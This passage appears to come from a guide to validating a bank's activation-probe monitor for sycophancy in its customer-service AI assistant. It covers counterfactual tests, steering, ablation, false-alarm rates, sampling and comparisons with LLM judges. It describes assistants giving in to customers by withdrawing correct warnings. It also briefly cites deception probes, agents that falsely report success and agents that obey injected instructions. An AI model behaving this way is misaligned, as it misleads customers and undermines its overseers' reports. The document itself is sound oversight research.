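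The validator can remove phrases such as "you're right" and "I apologise" from both sycophantic and acceptable replies, run the conversations through the model again and compare the scores. Any cut can make the text less natural and shift the activations, so the validator should also remove the same number of ordinary words from another copy of each reply as a control. The words that make a reply sycophantic have to stay. For example, if the validator deletes the sentence that withdraws the warning about the early-repayment charge, the reply is no longer sycophantic and the score should fall.

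The monitor should also be tested on replies that apologise without giving in. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* gives an example in which a model abandoned its correct answer to a question about dinosaurs when the user doubted it. After the researchers altered its activations, the model still apologised and praised the user for questioning it, but repeated the correct answer. A monitor that flags such a reply is responding to the polite wording rather than to whether the model gave in. According to the bank's design record, apologies tend to raise the score, so the monitor could well fail this test.

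### Counterfactual inputs

A counterfactual test changes a fact that determines the correct label and keeps everything else the same. If the monitor detects the trait, its score should change with the label. Few published detectors seem to have been tested this way, and the results in Sadhu and colleagues' study are poor.

Sadhu and colleagues give the example of a company that kept personal data for 400 days under a rule requiring deletion within 90. A detector correctly flags the case, but it also flags it when someone deletes the rule or replaces it with an unrelated one. They call this rule blindness. To measure it, they rebuilt their own detector several times with different versions of the rule.

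| Text given to the detector | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| The case and the correct rule | 0.952 |
| The case and no rule | 0.955 |
| The case and a shuffled rule | 0.955 |
| The case and a rule from another field | 0.955 |
| The correct rule and no case | 0.563 |

Removing the rule did not cause a significant drop in any of the 20 domains. The commercial and open detectors that Sadhu and colleagues tested did no better. Some never receive the rule, so they cannot apply it. Latent Policy Guard receives it and correctly identified the governing clause 91% to 95% of the time. Yet it changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases when the researchers replaced that clause with one permitting the conduct. A reviewer who saw the right clause beside each verdict would naturally but wrongly assume that the detector had applied it.

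These results could simply reflect easy datasets. If nearly every case is an obvious violation or obviously fine, a detector can do well without the rule. Sadhu and colleagues therefore wrote 200 sets of four examples. Each set combines two rules with two cases, so that each case breaks one rule and complies with the other. Neither the rule nor the case alone predicts the label, and a baseline using only word counts scored exactly 0.500.

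The original detector scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on these examples. The best probe trained specifically on them scored 0.670 and got all four answers right in 11% of sets, against 6.25% for guessing. A language model that had to answer immediately scored 0.507. When allowed to reason step by step, the same model scored 0.849 on a sample of 40 sets and got all four answers right in 74% of them. The task is solvable, but the fast detectors could not reliably combine a rule with a case.

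The bank's monitor faces the same kind of task. "You're right, there is no charge" is sycophantic if the mortgage has a charge and a proper correction if it doesn't. The validator can write sets of four conversations in which the assistant always ends up agreeing with the customer:

| Mortgage terms supplied to the assistant | Assistant says there is a charge, then agrees there is none | Assistant says there is no charge, then agrees there is one |
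|---|---|---|
| Early-repayment charge | Sycophantic | Acceptable correction |
| No early-repayment charge | Acceptable correction | Sycophantic |

A monitor that detects agreement will give all four conversations high scores. One that detects the phrase "no charge" will get half of them wrong. To score the conversations correctly, the monitor needs activations in which the language model has combined the mortgage terms with its own reply. If the bank doesn't put the terms in the assistant's prompt and the model didn't learn them in training, no probe can pass this test.

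Research on sycophancy gives some reason to expect a better result than Sadhu and colleagues found for compliance. Vennemeyer and colleagues used both true and false user claims, so agreement could be genuine or sycophantic. Their directions distinguished the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6 to 0.8 in layers 5 to 15 of the main model, but above 0.97 in layers 20 to 30, so the later activations contained information about whether the agreement was justified. A probe on too early a layer might therefore flag every kind of agreement. However, checking a particular customer's mortgage terms is harder than checking the simple sums and facts in these experiments.

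Lie-detection probes can fail badly when a related behaviour changes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that one probe scored 0.90 on answers written by Llama 3.3 70B, but 0.11 on a dataset designed to separate lying from compliance with instructions.

A monitor that passes its tests on mortgages may not detect sycophancy in general. Baez and colleagues trained a probe on factual sycophancy and tested it on opinion sycophancy, where the model moves from a neutral position to the user's. On Gemma its AUROC was 0.91, almost as high as for a probe trained on opinions, but on Llama it was 0.61, compared with 0.92 for the probe trained on opinions. The bank's written purpose for the monitor covers only product statements, so a failure on opinions wouldn't count against it, but would be a good reason not to call the monitor a "sycophancy monitor" in a report to the board.

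### Steering

Steering a model along a probe's direction tests whether that direction can make sycophancy more or less common. Adding any large vector can disturb a model, so validators need to compare the results with those for random directions.

*Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* shows that the link between detection and steering can be weak. One of its probes used the residual stream, the running sum of activations that passes from layer to layer, and detected sycophancy on Gemma-3-4B with 99.6% accuracy. The researchers then tried to reduce the share of correct answers that the models abandoned when a user challenged them.

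| Direction added | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Probe direction in the residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random direction in the MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% |
| Random direction in the attention heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Probe directions in selected attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |

Steering with the direction from the residual stream had almost no effect on Gemma. On Llama, it reduced sycophancy by about as much as random directions did. Only the directions from attention heads made a clear difference. A validator who required successful steering would have rejected a probe that detected sycophancy almost perfectly on the researchers' data.

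A direction that steers well can be a poor detector. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, Buchan (2026) computed the difference between a model's activations when it disagreed with users and when it agreed. In the test, users took opposite sides on 25 topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better. Steering with this difference cut the model's agreement by 89% on topics where it had usually agreed with both sides, which is a large reduction in sycophancy by the usual standard.

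But steering also made the model 20% less likely to agree with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round. Buchan found that sycophantic and factual agreement lay equally far along the steering direction, even though they differed elsewhere in the activations. A monitor based on this direction would give both kinds of agreement similar scores. Vennemeyer and colleagues had more success because their directions contrasted sycophantic agreement with other behaviours, including genuine agreement. Adding the resulting direction increased sycophantic agreement while leaving genuine agreement and praise almost unchanged.

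For the bank, this makes the choice of training examples more important than the steering test. A third of the acceptable examples in the design record show the assistant rightly accepting a correction, which should help the probe avoid Buchan's problem. The crossed mortgage conversations test this more directly and don't require the supplier to let anyone alter the assistant's activations.

### Ablation and necessity

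Ablation takes something away instead of adding it. If sycophancy becomes rarer when a researcher removes the probe's direction, the model was presumably using it. The usual method subtracts the part of the activations h that lies along the probe's direction w:

new h = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) × w

The model then continues from the new activations. Even if its behaviour doesn't change, the model may still have used the information.

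An independent researcher has proposed a standard test of whether a linear probe's direction is necessary for the behaviour. Developers often show only that the direction can detect and steer it. The test first calculates a difference-of-means direction, then recalculates it after removing the largest source of variation within each group of examples. If the two directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.80, the test uses the original; otherwise it uses the corrected one. The chosen direction passes only if removing it clearly changes the behaviour in the expected way.

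In 22 test cases across four model families, the check found a direction that passed in all 17 cases where one existed, and raised an alarm in the other five. The researcher chose the 0.80 threshold using the same cases, so this is not an independent test. The result for sycophancy is still relevant to the bank, whose monitor uses logistic regression. On a Llama-3 model, removing the difference-of-means direction reduced sycophancy, but removing the logistic-regression direction had no clear effect.

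Removing a single direction gives limited evidence about whether a model uses the information a probe detects. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) illustrates this with a small example. Suppose a model records whether it has given in to the customer in two numbers, which are both 1 if it has and both 0 if it hasn't. A probe uses the first number. Ablation sets that number to zero, which disables the probe, but the second number still records whether the model gave in. If the model's later layers use the second number, its behaviour won't change, and the validator may wrongly conclude that the information was irrelevant. If they use the first, its behaviour will change even though the information is still there.

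Jiang tested this on small networks trained for tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested. After removing one direction, a newly trained probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then repeatedly trained probes and removed their directions until no linear probe could do better than guessing. In two pretrained models, removing all these directions eliminated 71% and 89% of task accuracy, while removing the same number of random directions eliminated less than 3%. These models were far smaller than a bank's assistant and the tasks were unrelated to sycophancy, but the logical problem applies to any single-direction test, including the proposed necessity check. Training a new probe after the ablation takes little compute and can show whether the information is gone.

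Ablation can also show whether people have explained a probe correctly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down a probe for true and false statements on Gemma-2-9B into features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe's weights, only 12 were among the 100 to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that appeared in both rankings changed 13% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for 16 features that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features.

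The gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5% when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Part of the mismatch also came from ranking features by the probe's weights alone, since a feature with a large weight contributes little if it is seldom active. When they took activity into account, the chosen features changed nearly 18% of answers. A developer who explains the bank's monitor by listing its largest weights could therefore misrepresent how it works, even if the monitor is accurate.

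### Moving the cost to validation

*No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability*, a forum post about probes for deception, argues that even a weighted sum needs this testing, because a developer can build a probe without understanding how deception works inside the model. Somebody then has to establish that the probe detects deception, and this may require much of the understanding the developer skipped.

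One reason the post gives is that people may not be able to label a reply as deceptive without knowing what was going on inside the model. Another is that if researchers prompt a model to deceive, the probe may pick up traces of the prompt. They can instead train a model to misbehave, but then they have to show that it misbehaves for the intended reason. Its replies may also differ from a normal model's in length or style, which makes the scores hard to compare.

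One could reply that banks accept many models because they perform well, without fully understanding why. SR 26-2 partly supports this. In it, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies recognise that a vendor may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still expect a bank to be able to validate the product, partly by comparing its outputs with outcomes. A bank can use a vendor's fraud model on this basis because customers soon report payments they didn't make.

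Which side is right depends mainly on whether the bank can observe the outcome. Nobody can observe whether a model intended to deceive, so the argument about hidden drawbacks is strong for deception. Under the bank's narrow definition of sycophancy, two employees can usually label a conversation by reading it and checking the product terms. *No Free Lunch on Pragmatic Interpretability* itself accepts that extensive behavioural tests may be good enough, and considers probes reasonable for tasks that people can judge from text.

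It therefore seems acceptable to approve this monitor based on its performance, although the bank has to pay people to read the replies. The tests must include the cases most likely to confuse the monitor. In an ordinary sample, most acceptable replies will be about opening hours or card limits, so a monitor that flags every concession could look accurate because concessions are rare. Counterfactual tests expose such a monitor without requiring a theory of how the language model becomes sycophantic.

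### Testing the bank's monitor

The validator should write down what would count as failure before running any tests. No supervisor has set numerical limits for these tests, so the ones below are judgements made for the example bank.

| Test | Result that would fail the monitor |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The retrained probe is clearly more than 50% accurate on new replies, with equal numbers in each group |
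| Random directions, after the same search | The best comes within 0.10 AUROC of the monitor |
| Word counts, sentiment and an LLM judge | None, but a tie removes the case for using activations unless the probe is cheaper |
| Removing apologies and similar phrases | AUROC falls by at least 0.05 more than after removing ordinary words |
| Crossed mortgage conversations | AUROC is below 0.80 |
| Steering and ablation | None |

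A failure with shuffled labels would probably come from an error in the data, which the developers could fix before trying again. The crossed conversations matter most because they test the monitor's stated purpose. An AUROC of 0.80 means the monitor scores a sycophantic concession above a justified one four times out of five. If the validator writes 50 sets of four, the estimate will be accurate to within about 0.06. With a result of 0.82, the true value could therefore be below 0.80, and the validator would need more conversations before anyone approved the monitor.

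Steering and ablation tests shouldn't decide whether the monitor detects sycophancy, because a monitor can detect it well without using the activations that cause it. If the bank can run these tests and the results are poor, it has reason to check the monitor more often and to be especially careful when the supplier updates the model. It should also drop any claim that the monitor reveals why the assistant is sycophantic.

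Suppose the monitor scores 0.55 on the crossed conversations but reliably distinguishes replies that give in from replies that don't. It then detects concessions, whether or not they are justified, so it fails as a sycophancy monitor. The bank might still want it, because staff could review the replies it flags. If the assistant rightly accepts 2,000 corrections a month, a perfect concession detector would flag those along with the 1,000 sycophantic replies, and staff could check all 3,000 against the product terms in about 50 hours. Before the bank used it this way, the developers would have to rewrite the statement of purpose, choose a new threshold and submit the monitor for validation again under its new description.

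## Outcomes analysis: how often the monitor is right

A monitor that responds to sycophancy and not to apologies may still make too many mistakes to be useful. In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies describe outcomes analysis as comparing a model's outputs with the corresponding real-world outcomes to see how well the model serves its objectives and the business. If the errors are material, or stay outside the performance limits the bank has set, the bank may have to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The agencies give back-testing as one method and say the approach depends partly on the data a bank has.

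A sycophantic reply, unlike a loan default, leaves no record of its own, and if a charge appears months later, people may not connect it with the conversation. The bank therefore has to pay people to label replies. If they label only the flagged replies, the bank will learn how many flags were correct but nothing about the sycophantic replies the monitor missed.

### False alarms in a month's traffic

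Suppose the monitor flags 80% of sycophantic replies (its sensitivity) and 5% of acceptable ones (its false positive rate). In one month at the example bank:

- 1,000 sycophantic replies × 80% = 800 caught and 200 missed
- 99,000 acceptable replies × 5% = 4,950 false alarms
- 800 / (800 + 4,950) = 14% precision

Staff who open a flagged reply will find nothing wrong about six times out of seven. A false positive rate of 0.5% with the same sensitivity would produce only 495 false alarms and raise precision to 62%. The monitor would still miss 200 replies, but reading the flagged ones would take 22 hours a month instead of 96.

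The general formula uses the base rate, which is the share of all replies that are sycophantic:

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

*StepShield* (2026) evaluates an LLM judge that flags misbehavior by AI agents. The judge caught 95.4% of the bad cases and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the others. Since 8.1% of the test cases were bad, its precision was about 60%. At the bank's base rate of 1%, the same error rates would give a precision of about 15%.

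Small validation sets can be even more misleading. In *PersistBench* (2026), which tests how assistants use long-term memories, a sycophancy judge had a precision of 83% on 50 human-labelled replies. The published figures imply that 31 of the 50 were sycophantic and that the judge wrongly flagged 5 of the other 19, or 26%. At that rate, it would raise about 26,000 false alarms a month at the bank, with a precision of 3%. It would probably do better, because most of the bank's replies are about things like card limits and should be easier to classify, but nobody could predict its performance there from the 83%.

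The bank's precision estimate is also uncertain because it relies on a guessed base rate. With 80% sensitivity and a 0.5% false positive rate, precision would be about 33% if 0.3% of replies were sycophantic and about 83% if 3% were.

A low overall false positive rate can also hide the fact that a monitor often flags justified corrections. At a rate of 1%, the monitor raises 990 false alarms a month. If nearly all of them fall on the month's 2,000 justified corrections, it flags about half of those corrections. Bajwa and Poesio acknowledge that they didn't test their sycophancy probes on genuine agreement, so their results may partly measure whether a reply echoes the user. The bank's validator should report the false positive rate for justified corrections separately.

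### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, and it averages over every possible threshold, including ones no bank would use. Two monitors can therefore have the same AUROC and very different value:

- Monitor A scores 80% of sycophantic replies above every acceptable reply, and scores the other 20% no differently from acceptable ones. Its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.
- Monitor B scores every sycophantic reply above 90% of acceptable replies but below the remaining 10%. Its AUROC is also 0.90.

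At a 5% false positive rate, monitor A catches 81% of sycophantic replies and monitor B catches none. Monitor B becomes useful only after raising 9,900 false alarms.

Real monitors can come close to B. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes that predicted whether an AI agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in the material it read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. It also raised no false alarms, so the threshold was stricter than necessary. At a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 10%, it caught only about a tenth of the cases.

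Choosing the monitor with the highest AUROC can make the alarms worse. In another of Gao's experiments, which predicted whether a model would refuse a request, training a probe for low false positive rates reduced its AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918. But at the 10% threshold, it caught 81% of refusals instead of 78%, with fewer false alarms. This result was exploratory, and a similar attempt at 5% made detection worse. Still, the bank's developers compared 144 candidates by AUROC, so they may have discarded a better one.

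### Choosing a threshold

A bank that raises the threshold to cut the false positive rate from 5% to 0.5% will also catch fewer sycophantic replies. If the scores of sycophantic and acceptable replies follow bell curves of equal width, a monitor that catches 80% of sycophantic replies at a 5% false positive rate has an AUROC of 0.96. At 0.5%, the same monitor catches only 46%. Catching 80% at that rate would take a monitor with an AUROC of 0.99.

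The table shows the weaker monitor's results at five thresholds. The last column gives the extra review time for each additional sycophantic reply caught, compared with the row above, at one minute per flag.

| False positive rate | Caught | False alarms | Precision | Minutes per extra reply caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 460 | 495 | 48% | 2 |
| 1% | 560 | 990 | 36% | 6 |
| 2% | 670 | 1,980 | 25% | 10 |
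| 5% | 800 | 4,950 | 14% | 24 |
| 10% | 890 | 9,900 | 8% | 56 |

The right row depends on what a missed reply costs. In the earlier example, 50 customers a month each lose $2,000, which averages $100 per sycophantic reply. In the last row, each extra reply caught takes 56 minutes of review, which costs $37 at $40 an hour, so even that row looks worthwhile. If the bank holds flagged replies, customers also have to wait, and valuing each unnecessary wait at $1 adds $55 per extra reply caught. That brings the total to $92, just below $100. A bank that counted only its own losses would choose a much stricter threshold and flag fewer replies, since customers bear most of the cost of a miss.

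Staff time may be the first limit on the choice of threshold. The threshold in the last row would produce 10,790 flags a month, more than one full-time reviewer can read, and leave nobody to read a random sample. If the bank sets aside 50 hours a month for flags, it can review 3,000, so the most sensitive threshold it can use is the one in the 2% row. The threshold in the design record has a false positive rate of about 1%, so the bank could lower it to the 2% row's threshold and catch roughly 110 more replies a month.

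Kramár and colleagues at Google chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, in which the false alarm rate on ordinary requests had ten times the weight of the miss rate on attacks. With the same weights at the bank's base rate, one missed reply would still count as much as about ten false alarms, because one percentage point of false alarms is 990 replies and one percentage point of misses is only 10.

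What happens after an alarm also affects how precise the flags need to be. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) gives a formula for monitors that prompt a model to reconsider a step in its reasoning:

minimum precision = harm from a false alarm / (harm from a false alarm + benefit from a correct alarm)

For Llama-3.1-8B, at least 56% to 59% of alarms had to be correct for the intervention to help on balance, because the model often abandoned correct reasoning after a false alarm. For another model, the intervention could still help on balance with more than 70% of alarms wrong. With the bank's figures of $100 per miss and under $2 per false alarm, human review is worthwhile at a precision of only about 2%. The bank would need a much more precise monitor if alarms triggered automatic rewrites of replies.

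Staff and managers should not read the score as the probability that a reply is sycophantic. The developers trained the probe on equal numbers of sycophantic and acceptable replies, but in real traffic acceptable replies are 99 times as common. Even if the scores were accurate probabilities on the training mix, a reply scoring 0.87 in real traffic would have only about a 6% chance of being sycophantic. On the training mix, that score would mean odds of 0.87 to 0.13, or 6.7 to 1, and dividing by 99 to adjust for real traffic gives 0.068 to 1.

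The false positive rate is an estimate. If the true rate were 1%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms among 299 independent acceptable replies, so a bank that wants to be 95% confident of staying below 1% needs at least 299. Gao calculates that a 5% limit requires 59. With the minimum number, the bank has to set the threshold at the highest score among the acceptable replies, which may make the monitor much less sensitive. The bank's developers had 2,969 acceptable replies and let the monitor flag 30 of them, which gives only about an even chance that the true rate is below 1%. To be 95% confident, they should have allowed about 20.

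False alarms also add up over a conversation. If each reply has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, a customer who receives ten acceptable replies has nearly a 10% chance of at least one. At 5% per reply, the chance is about 40%. Errors within a conversation are probably related, so the true figures may be lower. The bank should still report false alarms per conversation as well as per reply.

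### Looking for the misses

Suppose the validator has 100 replies that raters agree are sycophantic, and the monitor flags 80 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 71% to 87%. If the bank requires at least 75%, this result is inconclusive. Halving the width of the interval would take about 400 sycophantic replies.

Finding even 100 examples by reading at random means labelling about 10,000 replies. That takes 167 hours at a minute each, or 333 hours if two people label every reply, as the bank's definition requires.

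Sensitivity is no easier to estimate by reading only unflagged replies. With a 5% false positive rate, the monitor leaves 94,250 replies unflagged. The 200 misses make up 0.2% of these, so a random sample of 1,000 would contain about two. If raters find exactly two, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 680. With 800 replies caught, that puts sensitivity anywhere from 54% to 97%. Raters have a 12% chance of finding no misses, and even then there could be about 280.

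Stratified sampling makes better use of the raters' time. The validator divides the traffic into groups, samples more heavily where sycophancy is likely, and weights the results to match the full traffic. Under the bank's definition, a reply can be sycophantic only if the customer has disagreed with a correct statement. Suppose a text search finds 8,000 replies a month that follow a disagreement, and these include 950 of the 1,000 sycophantic ones. A random sample of 800 from those 8,000 would contain about 95 sycophantic replies, nearly as many as a random sample of 10,000 from all traffic.

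The validator still has to sample the other 92,000 replies, because the search will miss some disagreements. If raters read 200 of these, each one represents 460 replies. A single sycophantic reply in that sample would therefore add 460 to the estimated total, so the validator should sample more of this group before relying on the result.

Sampling replies that score just below the threshold is also useful, particularly for deciding whether to lower it. But that sample leaves out the replies the monitor gets wrong by a wide margin. For the same reason, the text search shouldn't use the monitor's scores.

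An LLM judge can make a small set of human labels go further. To correct the judge's estimates, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring its errors on a set that people have also labelled. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compares ways of making the correction. One called PPI++ held up better than the standard correction when the judge was poor:

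estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all traffic − judge's rate in the sample)

For example, people might label 1.1% of a sample sycophantic, while the judge labels 3.0% of the same sample and 2.9% of the month's traffic. With λ = 1, the estimate is 1.0%. In practice, the data determine λ, which is smaller when the judge is less informative. Fiedler also found that the same judge could be far better at marking one model's answers than another's. Reusing one model's error rates for the other could make the less accurate model appear more accurate. The bank should therefore measure the judge's errors on its own assistant's answers.

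### Planted conversations and repeated runs

The validator can also plant test cases. Staff write conversations in which a customer wrongly denies a charge, send them to the assistant and label its replies. This can produce 100 sycophantic replies in days, but it can't measure how common sycophancy is in conversations with real customers or predict the monitor's precision there.

Planted cases tend to be too easy. The people who write them know what they are testing, so they often make the customer unusually blunt and make it unusually clear that the assistant has given in. If they also write the assistant's replies, the activations may differ from those the assistant produces when it writes its own. Cases based on the developers' training examples would favour the monitor even more. The validator should write the planted cases independently, include some where the customer's correction is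 justified, and check whether the monitor also does well on the few real cases that random sampling finds.

The assistant may also answer the same question differently each time. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (Garcia-Lorite and Merino, 2026) treats a reply as one draw from a range of possible replies. Garcia-Lorite and Merino, who work at the Spanish bank BBVA and the insurer VidaCaixa, propose running the same prompt many times, recording how often each outcome occurs, and weighting each outcome's loss by its frequency to get an expected loss.

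If the assistant gives in on 3 of 30 runs, the estimated rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 26%. At $100 per sycophantic reply, the expected loss is $10 each time a customer has that conversation. If a monitor caught 80% of the sycophantic replies and staff corrected them in time, the expected loss would fall to $2. Garcia-Lorite and Merino warn that rare outcomes may not appear in a limited number of runs and that the results apply only to the tested model and settings.

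Repeated runs can also help with labelling. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether everyday choices were good or bad. They put each question to a model 30 times and kept it only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. They then asked it another 30 times with the user stating the opposite preference. The models switched sides in 5% to 56% of replies. The bank could use the same method to check that its assistant normally gives the correct terms before treating a changed answer as sycophantic.

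Thirty runs of one conversation provide less evidence than 30 independent tests, because a monitor that misses one reply about a particular mortgage will probably miss similar ones. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of replies by 1 + (runs per conversation − 1) × within-conversation correlation. With ten runs of each of ten conversations and a correlation of 0.5, the 100 replies provide about as much evidence as 18 independent ones. To measure the monitor's sensitivity, the validator should use many conversations with a few runs each.

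### The high-stakes probes

The study by McKenzie and colleagues is the most useful published example for the bank's validator because it tested probes on real text after training them on artificial text, and compared them with language-model monitors. The probes were meant to detect high-stakes conversations, not sycophancy.

To create the training data, the researchers had GPT-4o invent pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and write messages that a person in each might send. They varied the tone, length, style and language, then removed ambiguous examples and those with the most obvious giveaway words. About 8,000 messages remained for training. A simple word-based classifier was still 88.9% accurate on this data.

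The six other datasets used to test the probes included medical reports, doctors' conversations with patients, social media posts about mental health and requests to chatbots, and only one was synthetic. On Llama-3.3-70B, the best design had an average AUROC of 0.916. Similar probes reached 0.913 on Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B, so the method wasn't limited to one large model. The probes also did much better than a word-based classifier trained on the same synthetic data, which suggests that they had learned more than vocabulary.

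A bank would face a harder task than McKenzie and colleagues did, because real traffic includes all the borderline cases and very few of its replies are positive. They used GPT-4o to label their test data, then removed ambiguous cases and balanced the numbers of positive and negative examples. When they checked about 20 examples per dataset themselves, they agreed with GPT-4o 87% of the time and with one another 78% of the time.

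How the probes compare with language models depends on the measure. By AUROC, the probes did about as well as medium-sized models and beat a prompted Llama-3.1-8B. When all monitors had a 1% false positive rate, the same Llama model caught more high-stakes cases than the probes did. At the bank, using the detection rates given earlier, the best probe (43%) would catch 430 replies with 30% precision, and the best language model (55%) would catch 550 with 36% precision.

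Gao reused data from this benchmark in October 2026, choosing thresholds to keep false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence. A classifier that used only words had an AUROC of 0.940 and caught 38% of high-stakes cases. A probe had an AUROC of 0.945 but caught 50%. Combined, they had an AUROC of 0.957 and caught 64%, or 74% when the false alarm limit was 10%. Actual false positive rates at the 5% limit were 1% or less, so these results are better than they may look. They also suggest that activations add some information beyond the text, though less than the bank might need.

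McKenzie and colleagues also searched for cases where their probes failed. A harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" triggered the probe, but the same question without "emergency" did not. Jokes and respectable wording, such as "responsible money laundering", sometimes lowered the scores of serious requests. A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than nearly all the language models, and McKenzie and colleagues don't know why. A bank's monitor could similarly do worse on one product, and an average over all products might not reveal it.

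The best probe needs roughly 16,000 calculations per token, not counting the work of producing the activations. Llama-3.1-8B needs 16 billion, about a million times as many, and Llama-3.3-70B needs 140 billion.

Savings on this scale matter to a company with hundreds of millions of users, but probably not to the example bank. If each reply and its conversation total 1,000 tokens, checking 100,000 replies with the larger Llama model takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁹ calculations. One modern data-centre chip could do that in roughly ten hours, for tens of dollars. The bank would spend far more on staff to read the flagged replies. A probe's speed may matter more than its cost, because a judge would have to finish processing each reply before the customer saw it.

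Because probes take little compute, the bank could also run a separate one for each form of sycophancy. In *GateWatch*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 very small probes at once on Gemma-2-9B, and the model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed. But the probes averaged only 80% accuracy over 24 tasks. If a sycophancy probe wrongly flagged 20% of acceptable replies, the bank would have 19,800 false alarms a month.

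### An LLM judge as the benchmark

The Federal Reserve and the other agencies suggest benchmarking against other models under conceptual soundness. Benchmarking also belongs in outcomes analysis, because a sensitivity of 70% is hard to assess without knowing what else the bank could have used. The natural benchmark here is an LLM judge that reads the conversation, the product terms and the reply.

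The comparison is fair only if both systems have the same false positive rate or raise the same number of alarms. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) tested probes that detect attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and set every system to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chats. A probe on Claude Sonnet 4 resisted attacks almost as well as separate classifiers but flagged more harmless scientific requests.

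LLM judges don't always find more cases than other monitors when both flag the same share of outputs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested ways to find AI agents that had reported success after failing at a task. When each method flagged 10% of cases, a lightweight detector found 72% of the false reports and the best LLM judge found only 13%. The judges made errors because the reports were worded confidently. The detector didn't use activations, so this isn't evidence for probes. But a sycophancy judge could make similar errors when an assistant politely and confidently withdraws a correct warning.

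Kramár and colleagues at Google compared how well probes and 2025 versions of Gemini detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash and the selected probe both missed 8.6% of short attacks, but the probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 0.3% for Flash. On a weighted measure of all errors, Flash scored 2.0%, the selected probe 2.6%, and a simple probe that averaged over tokens 6.2%. The simple probe missed 99% of attacks in very long inputs. The bank's monitor also averages over tokens, and its developers haven't tested it on long conversations.

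For sycophancy, the published comparison appears to favour probes heavily. In *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features*, Bohacek, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to classify replies as sycophantic, neutral or rejecting. Their best probes were 98.3% accurate on the main test set, while Gemini judges scored 54% to 64%.

The labels probably explain much of this gap. Bohacek and colleagues created the sycophantic replies by asking the model to rewrite neutral ones three times in a row, making them more sycophantic each time, and they made the probes' training examples the same way. The supposedly neutral replies were also fairly flattering, with an average score of 6 from a Gemini judge on a scale from −10 to 10. If the three groups were equally large, a judge that identified both extremes correctly but called every neutral reply sycophantic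 would score 67%. The results show that probes can recognise replies made this way, but not that they would beat a judge on a bank's traffic.

Jiang and colleagues also found that small judges did little better than guessing, with average AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.59. However, the judges saw only the reply, without the user's question or the model's usual answer. Even a person couldn't apply the bank's definition from the reply alone.

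Nobody appears to have published a comparison between a sycophancy probe and a current LLM judge at a fixed false positive rate on ordinary traffic, so the validator has to run one. The validator can adjust the judge's threshold only if the judge produces a score rather than just a verdict. McKenzie and colleagues got scores by offering the judge two possible answers and comparing how likely it was to give each. If only a verdict is available, the validator can set the monitor's threshold so that its false positive rate matches the judge's. Human raters must supply the labels, because a judge would score 100% against its own.

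The validator should test the monitor and the judge on the same replies. Suppose that, out of 100 sycophantic replies, both catch 62, only the judge catches 18, only the monitor catches 8, and both miss 12. The judge catches 80 in total and the monitor 70, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 20 points. The validator couldn't be sure that the judge was better, though the bank would have little reason to prefer the monitor unless it needed the speed.

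### Combining the monitor and the judge

In the same example, the two systems together catch 88 replies. A bank could use both by having staff read every reply that either one flags, but this would produce more false alarms. In a cascade, by contrast, the monitor scores every reply and the judge reads only some of them.

McKenzie and colleagues sent the cases with monitor scores closest to the median to a language model and averaged the two scores. For most of the language models, this worked better than either system alone. With a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the cascade matched the language model's performance while using it on only 40% of cases. They don't recommend selecting cases this way in a real system. In their balanced data, the median was near the boundary between high and low stakes, but the median reply at the bank is ordinary, so this method would send the judge ordinary replies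 instead of borderline ones.

Kramár and colleagues used two thresholds for their probe's scores. Their system accepted requests that scored below the lower threshold, flagged those above the upper one, and sent the rest to Gemini. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error were wide.

The bank could use the monitor at its 10% false positive rate and have the judge read everything it flags. Assume again that the judge correctly labels 90% of sycophantic replies and 98% of acceptable ones:

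- The monitor flags 890 sycophantic and 9,900 acceptable replies.
- The judge keeps 890 × 90% = 801 of the sycophantic ones.
- It also keeps 9,900 × 2% = 198 of the acceptable ones.

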